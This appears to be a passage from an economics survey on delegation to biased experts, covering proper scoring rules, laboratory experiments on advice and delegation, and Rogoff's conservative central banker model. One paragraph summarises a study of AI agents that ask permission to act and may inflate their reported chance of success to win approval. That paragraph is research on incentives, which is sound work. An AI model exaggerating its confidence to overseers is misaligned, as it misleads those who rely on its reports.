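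She has to know that amount. Boutilier shows that if her estimate of the forecaster's benefit from each decision could be wrong by up to δ, the forecaster may gain up to 2δ by misreporting. The scheme may also be expensive, since a forecaster with a large stake might refuse to take part unless she pays him generously. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to prefer experts whose interests are close to theirs or whose stakes are small.

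Alternatively, the regulator can let the expert exaggerate and require a higher report before blocking. Suppose the regulator with a threshold of 0.7, which had no use for the institute's advice, now fines the institute 10(r − x)² and blocks only after reports of 0.9 or more. A block is worth the credence minus 0.3 to the institute, in the same units as the fine. At a credence of 0.7, the block is worth 0.4, and claiming 0.9 costs an extra 10 × 0.2², which is also 0.4. At a higher credence, the block is worth more and claiming 0.9 costs less. At a lower one, the extra fine exceeds the value of the block. The regulator therefore blocks exactly when the credence is above 0.7 and gains 0.045, the same as if it knew the credence.

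Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, develop this idea for AI agents that ask permission to act and report how likely the action is to succeed. In their model, approval is worth the same to the agent whatever credence it holds. They prove that a raised bar sorts agents correctly under every strictly proper scoring rule, as long as approval isn't worth too much to them. The right bar doesn't depend on how common different credences are, but to set it the overseer must know how much the agent values approval relative to its score.

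No fixed bar works if the stake is larger than the largest expected penalty for exaggerating. If the regulator's fine were only 4(r − x)², an institute at 0.7 would expect to pay 0.36 more for claiming certainty and would gain 0.4 from the block. Institutes slightly below 0.7 would then claim certainty too. The regulator could restore the right cutoff by blocking after only 90% of such claims, but it would then let through some technologies it would rather block. The inflated reports also mislead other users, such as an insurer that treats a reported 0.9 as the institute's true estimate.

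### When the decision hides the outcome

The mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, but a regulator that blocks a technology may never find out whether it would have caused an accident. If the institute can be fined only for forecasts about technologies that the regulator allows, even an institute with no stake in the decision may claim that every technology is dangerous, because it avoids fines when the regulator blocks them.

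*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company chooses between solar and wind power. The company pays experts for improving the current forecast, but only for the option it chooses. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

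If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because the expert hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, the worse option, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the forecast for solar.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They considered a principal that always takes the option with the best forecast. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they proved that no scoring rule that treats the options alike can guarantee that such a principal picks the option it would prefer if it had the expert's knowledge.

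Chen and colleagues show that a principal can restore a strict incentive for honesty about every option by choosing at random, giving each option some chance, and dividing the expert's score by the probability of the option chosen. If a regulator allows a technology only 1% of the time after an alarming forecast, it multiplies the score by 100 when it does allow the technology, so the expert expects the same score as if the regulator had tested both options. Chen and colleagues compare this with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the unlikely ones count for more.

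This remedy seems unusable for dangerous technologies. The regulator would sometimes have to allow something it believed would cause a disaster, and it would want to cancel the lottery after hearing the forecast. The theorem also assumes that experts care only about their scores.

A principal that only wants to know which option is best can avoid the lottery by giving the expert a share in the result. For the regulator with a threshold of 0.7, allowing a technology brings benefits of 0.7 and an accident costs 1. With a one-tenth share, the institute gains 0.07 if the regulator allows the technology and there is no accident, loses 0.03 if there is an accident, and gets nothing if the regulator blocks the technology. An institute with no other interest would recommend allowing the technology exactly when its credence that there will be an accident is below 0.7, and nobody has to know whether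 a blocked technology would have caused one.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the principal follows the expert's recommendation, every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert such shares. If the principal sells them at rising prices, the expert buys until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, so its purchases reveal the expected value of the option it recommends.

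The principal can't strictly reward honesty about anything else, such as how variable the results will be, without distorting the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a version of Brier's rule in which better forecasts score higher. An honest forecaster scores 1 for recommending an option that is certain to fail, but only 0.1 for recommending the best option if it has ten equally likely results, so the forecaster recommends the certain failure.

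Giving the institute a share of the regulator's payoff can reduce its bias without removing it. If the institute still gains its credence minus 0.3 from a block, a one-third share raises its threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, which is just enough to make the regulator with a threshold of 0.7 willing to follow its advice. To write such a contract, a public regulator would first have to assign monetary values to accidents and benefits.

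Competition is another possible remedy. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score, so each gains only what the others lose. If the principal judges each option by its most favourable forecast and picks the best option, it ends up with the one it should prefer. A further remedy, listed in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), is to score forecasts of a substitute outcome or of something that happens before the decision. For example, a regulator could ask the institute to predict the results of an independent safety test that will take place whether or not the regulator blocks the technology.

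### Why scoring is weak for rare catastrophes

Scoring works best when there are many outcomes to check. If an institute believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1% but reports 5%, the quadratic rule raises its fine by only 0.0016 on average. The regulator would have to multiply the fine by more than 60 to outweigh even a stake of 0.1 in the decision. An honest institute would then owe about 61 if the catastrophe happened, over 600 times its stake, and probably couldn't pay.

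The *logarithmic rule*, which scores the expert by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is more sensitive to small probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to principals that care about the difference between very low and extremely low risks. Under the quadratic rule, an institute's expected penalty for understating a 1% risk as 0.1% is only a twentieth of its expected penalty for overstating the risk as 5%. Under the logarithmic rule, it is more than half. But the institute is penalized for understating the risk only if the catastrophe happens, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to enforce the penalty.

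Even without heavy fines, a long record could expose an institute that exaggerates. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number. For rare events, even large relative errors are hard to detect. Suppose an institute puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5% in each of a series of similar, independent cases. If its forecast is right, the chance of seeing no catastrophe falls below 5% only after 59 cases. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses between 2,000 and 20,000 observations to compare forecasts of events with a probability of 0.001.

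*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that scoring forecasts only on the disasters that happened turns a proper scoring rule into an improper one. An institute that expects an inquiry only after an accident does best by always predicting an accident. For forecasts of how large a disaster could be, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a further problem, a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can distinguish forecasts by how they treat the extreme tail.

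Forecasters can still build a record on more ordinary questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast long-term risks to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025, the institute could score them on 38 near-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall.

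Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks. The specialists had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. A regulator could use such comparisons to judge who understands the pace of the technology, but they help much less in deciding whether a 1% or a 5% chance of catastrophe is closer to the truth.

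## How people choose and communicate in experiments

The models assume that principals pick whichever arrangement benefits them most, and that experts slant their advice whenever they gain by doing so. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying volunteers, many of them students, to play the two roles. The principals often kept decisions they would have done better to delegate, and the experts told the truth more often than the standard equilibria allow.

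### An experiment with one state of conflict

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) compared asking for advice with limited delegation. They recruited 466 people in Amsterdam and made half of them managers and half workers. In each round a manager and a worker had to settle on project A, B or C, and only the worker knew which of four states applied. The table gives the points each earned, with the manager's first.

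| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 (conflict) | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

In the first three states, which are equally likely, the manager and the worker want the same project. In state 4 the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. The *alignment* of interests is the probability that the state is one of the first three. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof set it at 0.75, 0.6 or 0.4.

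Managers who asked for advice received a message from the worker, who could lie, and then chose a project. Managers who delegated fixed a set of permitted projects, and the worker chose one of them. The best delegation set contains all three projects when alignment is 0.75, A and B when it is 0.6, and only A when it is 0.4. At all three levels, a manager with no information should always choose A.

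### How advice can beat delegation in this game

Dessein's theorem doesn't apply to this game, because the decision-maker and the expert disagree in only one state and there are only three projects to choose from. At an alignment of 0.6, asking the expert for advice can be better than any form of delegation.

A manager who delegates has to decide whether to permit C. She earns only 10 points in the conflict state if she permits it, and only 10 in state 3, where both sides want C, if she forbids it. Forbidding C is better and earns her 70 points on average, compared with 64 from always choosing A.

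If the manager asks for advice instead, the worker has no reason to lie in the first three states. Suppose he always claimed state 3 when the true state was 4. At this alignment, state 4 is twice as likely as state 3, so a manager who heard "state 3" would choose A, and the worker would do better to claim state 2 and get the compromise. But if he never claimed state 3 falsely, the manager would believe the claim and choose C, so the worker would again want to claim state 3 when the true state was 4.

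The game has an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. In state 4, the worker claims state 3 with probability 5/11 and state 2 with probability 6/11. A manager who hears "state 3" chooses C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11. Either lie then earns the worker 80 points on average, so he has no reason to prefer one over the other. The manager averages 75.3 points.

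The worker accepts the compromise more than half the time because claiming state 3 might get him A, his worst outcome. When the state really is 3, the manager still chooses C in most cases. A mediator's random errors have a similar effect in the uniform-quadratic case. Delegation can't produce this effect because a worker who holds the decision takes his favourite permitted project.

The manager can't count on the extra points, because the game also has an equilibrium in which the worker reveals only whether the state is 1. In that equilibrium the manager earns 70, the same as from the best limited delegation. At an alignment of 0.4, the mixed equilibrium no longer exists, and the theory predicts that messages convey no information.

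### What the managers chose and earned

Everyone first played 20 rounds in which the managers asked for advice and 20 in which they delegated. In later rounds, the managers chose between the two. The table shows their choices in the first ten of those later rounds.

| Manager's choice | Alignment 0.75 | Alignment 0.6 | Alignment 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the decision and asked | 63% | 65% | 71% |
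| Delegated, permitting three projects | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| Delegated, permitting two | 7% | 27% | 16% |
| Delegated, permitting one | 1% | 4% | 13% |

The overall rate of delegation did not differ significantly between the three alignment levels, but the limits managers set did. Managers who delegated permitted an average of 2.7 projects at the highest level, 2.0 at the middle and 1.6 at the lowest, as the ally principle predicts. In nearly half of the cases of delegation at the 0.4 level, however, the manager permitted only one project, so the worker had no real choice.

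In the second of the experiment's two waves, managers could not set limits during their last ten rounds. They delegated in only 15% of cases at an alignment of 0.6 and 6% at 0.4, compared with 35% and 29% when the same managers could set limits. Refusing to delegate was sensible, because full delegation to a self-interested worker earns a manager 60 points on average at 0.6 and 43 at 0.4, less than she would get by ignoring the worker and choosing A.

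Workers also rarely retaliated against limits on their choices. A worker confined to A and B could punish the manager in state 3 by choosing A, which earned both of them nothing, but workers did this in at most 10% of cases. Workers with a free choice usually favored themselves over the manager. They took C in about three-quarters or more of the conflict cases and chose the compromise in the rest.

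The next table compares the managers' earnings with what they would have earned by always choosing A. The observed earnings come from the earlier rounds, in which the researchers imposed each arrangement. The predicted earnings follow from the payoffs above.

| Gain over always choosing A, in points | Alignment 0.75 | Alignment 0.6 | Alignment 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, predicted without mixing | 17.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
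| Asking, predicted with mixing | 24.1 | 11.3 | no such equilibrium |
| Asking, observed | 23.0 | 9.6 | −3.5 |
| Delegating, predicted with the best set | 22.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Delegating, observed | 21.2 | 0.9 | −9.5 |

Managers earned significantly more by asking than by delegating only when alignment was at the middle level. At that level, asking achieved most of what the mixed equilibrium predicts, while delegation achieved almost nothing, partly because over a third of managers permitted too many projects or too few. At the lowest alignment, managers lost points whether they asked or delegated. When they asked, they trusted messages they should have ignored, and when they had to delegate, more than half permitted two or three projects although only A was worth permitting.

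The preference for asking in this experiment was therefore not an obvious mistake, and it doesn't by itself show that people delegate too little. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran the first wave in 2014 and did not preregister the experiment, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting data. They argue that deriving the hypotheses from a formal model makes up for much of this, but outsiders can't check which predictions they made before seeing the data. The 0.75 results come only from the first wave and the 0.4 results only from the second, which used different message options, so differences between the two sets of results may not be due to alignment alone.

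### Why people hold on to decisions

Clearer evidence that people delegate too little comes from games in which the principal plainly does better by delegating. *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) used two games with an informed expert on whom the principal could not set limits. In one, the principal does better by keeping the decision even if the advice is worthless, and almost all principals kept it. In the other, advice should be worthless and the principal should do better by delegating. Most choices in that game were to delegate, but a sizeable minority of principals still kept the decision.

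Lai and Lim explain this with a *level-k* model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest experts tell the truth, slightly more sophisticated principals believe them, still more sophisticated experts exploit that belief, and so on. A principal who expects to meet a low-level expert has good reason to ask for advice. Some experts did reveal information, so the principals who kept the decision were partly right to expect it.

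That explanation doesn't fit the results of *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013). The experiment was a card game based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which authority makes an expert work harder. The 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich. The cards were hidden, and the principal and the expert each had a different best card, which earned them 40 points. Both could pay for a chance to see all the cards. Whoever had the right to decide picked the card, and the other could only recommend one.

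In two versions of the game, the expert's preferred option still earned the principal 35 points, so she should always have delegated. Principals delegated in only 35.5% of cases in the first version and 42.7% in the second. Those who delegated earned 30% more than those who kept control in the first version and 45% more in the second. People who chose to delegate may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the principals' own forecasts also suggest that they delegated too little. Given how hard they expected the expert to work, delegating would have earned them more in 68% of the cases where they kept control in the first version and 92% in the second.

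Practice helped only partly. In a longer game of 50 rounds with a larger reward for delegating, the delegation rate rose at first and then levelled off, averaging 56.5% over the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues attribute part of the reluctance to delegate to a dislike of being overruled. They compared two groups of principals who had delegated and ended up with the expert's favourite card. One group had learned where their own favourite was and saw the expert ignore it, while the other had learned nothing. Both groups earned the same from the card, but the overruled principals were less likely to delegate in the next round. Delegation was also more common in a version where principals could never learn anything, and so could never be overruled, even though the reward for delegating was smaller.

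People may also value control for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) measured this by asking principals for the lowest chance of success at which they would let an expert decide on a project. Suppose a principal earns 136 points on average by deciding herself. If the expert decides, she earns 190 points if the project succeeds and 100 if it fails, so delegating at a 40% chance of success would also earn her 136 on average. If she delegates only when the chance is at least 60%, which would earn her 154 on average, she seems to value control at about 18 points.

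A principal might keep control because she wants to avoid risk or cares what the expert earns, rather than because she values control itself. To test this, Bartling and his co-authors turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries, one for keeping control and one for delegating at the point where she was just willing to do so. Later in the session, they asked her to price these lotteries without telling her where they came from. If control had no value of its own, the two prices should match. On average, the 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher, and 83% of them put a positive value on control.

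The value principals placed on control roughly doubled when the stakes doubled. It was also higher when the two sides' interests were closely aligned than when they were far apart, even though a principal loses least by delegating when interests are aligned. Principals may therefore be reluctant to delegate even the easy cases.

In some experiments, principals are reluctant to delegate even when their alternative is to ask subordinates for information. *The Delegation of Decision Rights* (2016), an accounting study of this choice, also finds that superiors delegate less often than they should according to economic theory.

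An expert's messages may not persuade a principal to delegate. In *Watch your words*, Antinyan, Corazzini and colleagues (2023) let one player send a message before the other decided whether to hand over the decision. When handing it over meant giving up a lot, the messages raised expectations but did not change how often people delegated, and they were often accompanied by deception. When less was at stake, senders made vaguer promises, which they expected to influence the other side's beliefs but which did not.

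### How honest the advice is

In the Amsterdam experiment, workers told the truth or recommended the project that was best for both in 92% to 99% of the cases where interests agreed. In the conflict state, they told the truth or declined to give any information in only 2% of cases at an alignment of 0.75, 7% at 0.6 and 12% at 0.4. In nearly all the other cases they claimed state 2 or state 3, as the mixed equilibrium predicts, but at 0.75 they asked for the compromise in 43% of cases, compared with a predicted 9%.

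At the lowest alignment, the theory predicts no useful messages, yet workers kept telling the truth whenever interests agreed. A few trusting managers would be enough to explain this. In state 3, a worker who claims state 2 can get B and earn 10 points, while one who tells a trusting manager the truth gets C and earns 100. If more than one manager in ten believes the message, telling the truth in state 3 earns more on average than lying, even if all the other managers ignore it.

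A dislike of lying is a limited explanation for the workers' honesty in the conflict state. At the end of each session, the same workers played a different game, in which they reported a number from 1 to 6 and earned more for higher reports. In this game, 34% always told the truth and 39% always reported 6, but the more honest workers were not significantly more honest in the conflict state. A regulator that picks an expert for its general reputation for candour might therefore be disappointed when their interests conflict.

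*Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment in which the vast majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best response to what they believed the receiver would do. Given their beliefs, most senders who told the truth therefore had a selfish reason to do so.

The form of the question also seems to matter. At an alignment of 0.6, workers who could only make statements about the state were open about a conflict in 15.7% of cases, compared with 2.5% for those who could only recommend a project. At 0.4, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. This modestly supports asking an institute what it found instead of what it would do.

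The findings above concern experts who agree with the principal most of the time. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert wants to exaggerate in every state. Cai and Wang (2006) tested this harder case in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Senders' messages revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than that equilibrium predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same overcommunication among Taiwanese participants in games with three and five states.

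Despite the extra information, average earnings in Cai and Wang's experiment were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. This suggests that babbling is a less serious problem in practice than in theory, and supports using that equilibrium to predict the value of advice. But because people who asked for advice earned only about as much as the theory predicts, Dessein's ranking still holds where the bias is small and constant.

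*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which two committees with private information advised a legislature. Under an "open rule" the legislature could do as it liked. Under a "closed rule" it had to choose between a committee's proposal and the status quo, which comes close to delegation because the legislature can't amend the proposal. The committees' advice helped the legislature make better decisions even when their interests conflicted with its own.

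### From students to ministers

A designer should expect principals to delegate less than theory recommends, and experts to reveal more than it predicts. The experiments don't establish how large either difference would be in practice, because the sums were small. Participants in Amsterdam earned 20 to 26 euros on average for about two hours, and those in the Zurich card game earned about 34 francs for one hour. The value of control doubled with the stakes, which suggests that it won't vanish when more money is involved. But even at the higher stakes the largest prize was about 34 francs, and nobody knows whether a minister would give up a sixth of a programme's value to stay in charge of it.

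The participants also faced a simpler situation than real institutions do. They knew exactly what every outcome was worth to both sides, and most of them had a new anonymous partner in every round. The software enforced every grant of authority, so no principal could take a decision back. A ministry deals with the same agency for years, answers to courts and newspapers, and usually decides through committees. Some of these differences could make real institutions more willing to delegate. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof mention a separate line of experiments on delegation as a way to shift responsibility, and a minister may be glad to hand over an unpopular choice.

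The direction of the findings is therefore more useful than the percentages. Researchers have found reluctance to delegate and surprisingly informative advice in several games, and both have plausible causes that should also apply outside the laboratory. Officials who know something about a subject will probably dislike being overruled by an agency, as the Zurich principals did. Letting them set limits may make them more willing to delegate, as it did in Amsterdam, provided somebody checks that the limits leave the agency a real choice.

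The evidence that advice works well comes mostly from experiments in which the experts already had the information. In the Zurich card game, where they had to work for it, 30% to 50% of the players without authority made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing and would nearly always have raised their earnings. Principals who kept control in the two versions that favoured delegation earned about a fifth less than the theory predicts. If an institute has not yet run its tests, a regulator that keeps the decision should worry more about whether the institute will make the effort to run them than about whether it will mislead the regulator.

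## Choosing an expert for its bias: independent central banks

A principal that can choose between experts will normally want the one whose preferences are closest to its own. Political scientists extend the ally principle to this choice, because doubling the expert's bias quadruples the loss to a regulator that delegates fully.

The rule assumes that the candidates are equally well informed. Suppose an unbiased institute has poor instruments, so the standard deviation of its errors is 0.15. If the regulator delegates to it, the regulator loses 0.15², or 0.0225, on average, more than twice the 0.01 it would lose with a fully informed institute whose bias is 0.1. Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz examined in *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004) how such results depend on a model's other assumptions, including whether the principal can commit and whether experts have to invest in their expertise.

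In *Delegating to Enemies* (2012), the law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule discuss reasons for choosing an opponent. One possible reason is that other people may trust an opponent's decision more. Suppose the public thinks an institute's credence in an accident is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a strict institute blocks a technology whenever its credence is above 0.3, its approval implies an average credence of 0.15. If a lenient institute blocks only above 0.7, its approval implies an average of 0.35. A regulator that wants to reassure the public does better with the strict institute, even if the regulator's own threshold is closer to that of the lenient institute.

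Central banking is a third exception. Many governments leave interest rates to officials who dislike inflation more than the government does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed how a society can gain from this difference in preferences.

### The temptation to inflate

Suppose firms and workers agree wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, wages buy less, labour becomes cheaper for firms, and they hire more people and produce more. In symbols,

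y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here y is output, measured in per cent above its normal level. Actual inflation is π and expected inflation is πᵉ, both measured in percentage points above the rate society wants. The shock ε, such as a jump in oil prices, averages zero and occurs after wages are agreed.

Society's loss is

π² + λ(y − k)²

where λ is the weight it puts on output and k is how far above normal it would like output to be. It wants more than normal output because taxes and monopolies hold the normal level down.

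Once wages are fixed, a legislature that shares these preferences and controls inflation will choose

π = (πᵉ + k − ε) × λ/(1 + λ)

Suppose λ = 1, k = 2, and there is no shock. If wage setters expected no excess inflation, the legislature would choose 1, because the extra output would be worth it. Wage setters can work this out, so they won't expect zero. They expect 2, the legislature then chooses 2, and output stays at its normal level.

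In general, inflation averages λk above the rate society wants, without any extra output. Economists call this excess the "inflation bias", although the example has no biased expert. The legislature would like to promise zero inflation, but it would break the promise as soon as people relied on it.

Economists first used this problem to argue for fixed rules. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that a government with a complete rule wouldn't need an independent central bank, only a technical office to apply the rule. But a complete rule would have to cover every possible shock. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff doubts that legislators could foresee them all, and notes that economists in 1960 knew much less about responding to oil shocks than they did by 1986.

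### How conservative should the banker be?

Rogoff's solution is to hand the decision to a "conservative" banker, who puts a lower weight, μ, on output than society does. By the same reasoning as before, average excess inflation is μk, so a lower μ means lower inflation. But the banker also does less to steady output. After a shock of ε, output ends up at ε/(1 + μ), so a banker with μ = 0 does nothing to offset the shock.

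If the standard deviation of the shocks is σ, society's average loss is

λk² + μ²k² + σ²(λ + μ²)/(1 + μ)²

No banker can remove the first term, because output can't stay above normal on average. The second term is the loss from excess inflation, and the third is the loss from the shocks.

As μ rises, the loss changes at the rate

2μk² − 2σ²(λ − μ)/(1 + μ)³

This is positive at μ = λ, so society gains by choosing a banker slightly more conservative than itself. It is negative at μ = 0, so society loses by choosing one who cares only about inflation. The best banker has a μ between 0 and λ.

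The table shows the results for λ = 1, k = 2 and σ = 2.

| Who decides | Weight on output | Average excess inflation | Standard deviation of output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature, or a banker who shares its preferences | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| The best conservative banker | 0.31 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Nobody, because a complete rule covers every shock | – | 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

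The best conservative banker achieves about three-quarters of the gain from a complete rule. Conservatism is more harmful when shocks are larger. With σ = 3, society's loss is 13 under a banker who cares only about inflation, compared with 12.5 under one who shares society's preferences.

Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 4%. A banker with society's preferences lets inflation rise to 4 points above the desired rate, which limits the fall in output to 2%. The best conservative banker holds excess inflation to 1.6 points and lets output fall by 3.1%. Once wages are fixed, the legislature would prefer excess inflation of 3.3 points. Rogoff describes a Congress that complains about its central banker's high interest rates but still reappoints him, because the prospect of another term keeps expected inflation down.

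### Commitment instead of information

In Dessein's theorem, the regulator delegates in order to use the institute's knowledge. It would take the decision back if it could learn the right level itself, and the institute's bias only ever hurts it. In Rogoff's model, the legislature can gain from delegating even if it knows everything the banker knows. When there are no shocks, an expert has nothing to find out, yet a banker who cares only about inflation still reduces society's loss from 8 to 4. A banker who shares the legislature's preferences would not help, because he would give in to the same temptation.

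Rogoff's argument applies only when someone outside the relationship, here the wage setters, acts on a forecast of the decision before the principal or the expert makes it. A safety regulator could face the same problem. Suppose companies have to invest in protective equipment before the regulator sets safeguards, and they know it will be reluctant to enforce strict rules on companies that haven't invested. Delegating the decision to an institute stricter than the regulator might then persuade them to invest. If nobody acts in advance, the regulator has no such reason to want a stricter institute.

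### A cap on inflation

Real central banks usually know things that legislatures don't, so both reasons for delegating can apply at once. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) study a central bank that shares society's preferences, is tempted to create surprise inflation and has private information about the economy. They find that, under standard conditions on how that information is distributed, society should cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap.

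The worked example shows why the answer resembles the cap on a biased institute. Before wages are fixed, society wants the bank to respond to each shock by setting inflation at −ε/2. Once wages are fixed, the bank wants inflation to be 1 + πᵉ/2 higher than that, whatever the shock. The temptation therefore works like a constant bias, even though the bank and society have the same preferences.

Suppose only the bank sees the shock, and all shocks between about −3.5 and 3.5 are equally likely, which keeps the standard deviation at 2. The best cap on inflation is then 0.55 points above the desired rate. The bank reaches the cap 69% of the time, and society's loss is 7.4, compared with 10 if the bank chooses inflation freely and 8 if the law fixes inflation at the desired rate. The cap does slightly worse here than the best conservative banker, but it doesn't require the legislature to find a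 person with the right preferences.

A stronger temptation calls for less discretion, as Athey and colleagues also find in their model. If k rises from 2 to about 3.5 in the example, the best cap falls to the desired rate, and the bank always sets inflation at the cap. If the shocks were public, the legislature could write a rule tying inflation to them and wouldn't need to give the bank any discretion.

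In *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989), Jeremy Stein used Crawford and Sobel's model to explain why a central bank's announcements about its plans are often vague. The bank knows its own goals better than investors do, and its statements move markets before it has to act on them. If investors believed precise statements, the bank would gain by distorting them slightly. It can still announce a broad range truthfully and be believed, for the same reason that a biased institute can say "low" or "high" and be believed.

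### Contracts and targets

Carl Walsh proposed in 1995 that governments could use a contract to correct the banker's incentives instead of choosing an unusual banker. The contract charges the banker a fixed amount for each point of inflation. In the worked example, a charge of 4 per point offsets the temptation to inflate, so a banker who otherwise shares society's preferences achieves the desired inflation rate on average. The banker also responds to shocks as society would like, because the charge per point is the same whatever the shock. Society's loss falls to 6, the same as under a complete rule.

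In 1997, Lars Svensson showed that a government can get the same result by giving the bank an inflation target below the rate society wants. If society wants 2% inflation and the temptation adds 2 points, the government tells the bank to aim for 0%. The bank overshoots by 2 points on average, which delivers 2%. This might be hard to explain to the public, which would see the bank miss its target year after year.

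A simpler solution is to tell the bank to aim for normal output. If the bank accepts this goal, k is zero and the temptation disappears. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, has argued that central bankers already behave this way. If he is right, a sensible appointee wouldn't have the temptation that Rogoff's conservative banker is meant to counter.

Society may want a conservative central banker even if it can also use inflation targets and contracts. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, consider wage setters who learn something about the coming shock before they sign their wage contracts. The excess inflation they expect then varies from year to year, and a fixed target or contract for the central banker can remove only its average. A conservative banker also reduces the variation.

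New Zealand has come close to a Walsh contract. Debelle and Fischer describe an agreement with the government that set the Reserve Bank's goals precisely and left the bank free to choose how to reach them. They call this freedom *instrument independence*, as opposed to *goal independence*, which lets a bank choose its own goals. They favour a clear mandate and accountability for results, because a bank isolated from politics may accept deeper recessions than the public would.

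### Does delegation only move the problem?

Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that a contract like Walsh's only moves the temptation to inflate from the central bank to the government. The government has to enforce the contract, but once wages are fixed it would prefer the higher inflation that the contract is meant to punish, so it may not impose the penalty.

Rogoff already considered a version of this objection in his 1986 paper. If a legislature can always overrule the central bank, the bank may be "a mere veil" for the legislature's own wishes. He concedes that the objection is serious, but replies that legislatures act slowly. They must hold hearings and debates, and creditors, who lose from surprise inflation, can use every stage to delay a change. The grant also only has to outlast the wage agreements that people make in reliance on it.

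Independence can also help when people only half believe in it. Suppose wage setters think there is an even chance that the legislature will overrule the best conservative banker and set inflation itself. They expect excess inflation of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 if they are sure the banker will decide and 2 if they are sure the legislature will. McCallum's objection therefore depends on whether overruling a central bank is harder than changing an inflation rate directly. It usually is, because a government cannot replace a governor or rewrite a statute in secret.

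A government might achieve the same result through reputation, without a legally independent central bank. If it resists the temptation to inflate this year, people may expect low inflation next year. Rogoff warns that this can be fragile, because the same models also allow outcomes in which the government never earns a good reputation.

Matthew Canzoneri raised the separate problem that the public can't be certain of a banker's preferences. Rogoff answered that people can still learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. They only need to believe that one group of candidates is more likely to resist inflation than another.

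More recent work supports the view that commitment matters a good deal. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues use a standard modern model of the economy and find that welfare is much lower when the central bank can't commit than under inflation targeting. In their model, inflation rises permanently if firms gain market power, which plays a similar role to k in the simple model.

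### The evidence on inflation

The best-known evidence comes from a 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which compared 16 industrial countries. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of 3.0% and 3.2% a year between 1955 and 1988. New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent ones, averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Inflation was also steadier where central banks were more independent, but economic growth and its variability showed no clear relationship with independence.

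Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation without harming output. Rogoff's model instead predicts that, among countries facing similar shocks, those with more conservative central bankers will have steadier inflation but less steady output. Debelle and Fischer found that countries with steadier inflation from 1960 to 1992 tended to have steadier output too, though the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they left out Greece. They suspect that countries with independent central banks also had more disciplined governments, which caused fewer shocks, and more capable policymakers.

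Debelle and Fischer did find that countries with more independent central banks lost more output in each recession. In the early 1980s, the United States lost 1.8% of GDP for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation, while Germany lost 3.6%, although Germany's Bundesbank was more independent than the US central bank and had an excellent reputation for resisting inflation. A trusted bank should have been able to reduce inflation with less lost output.

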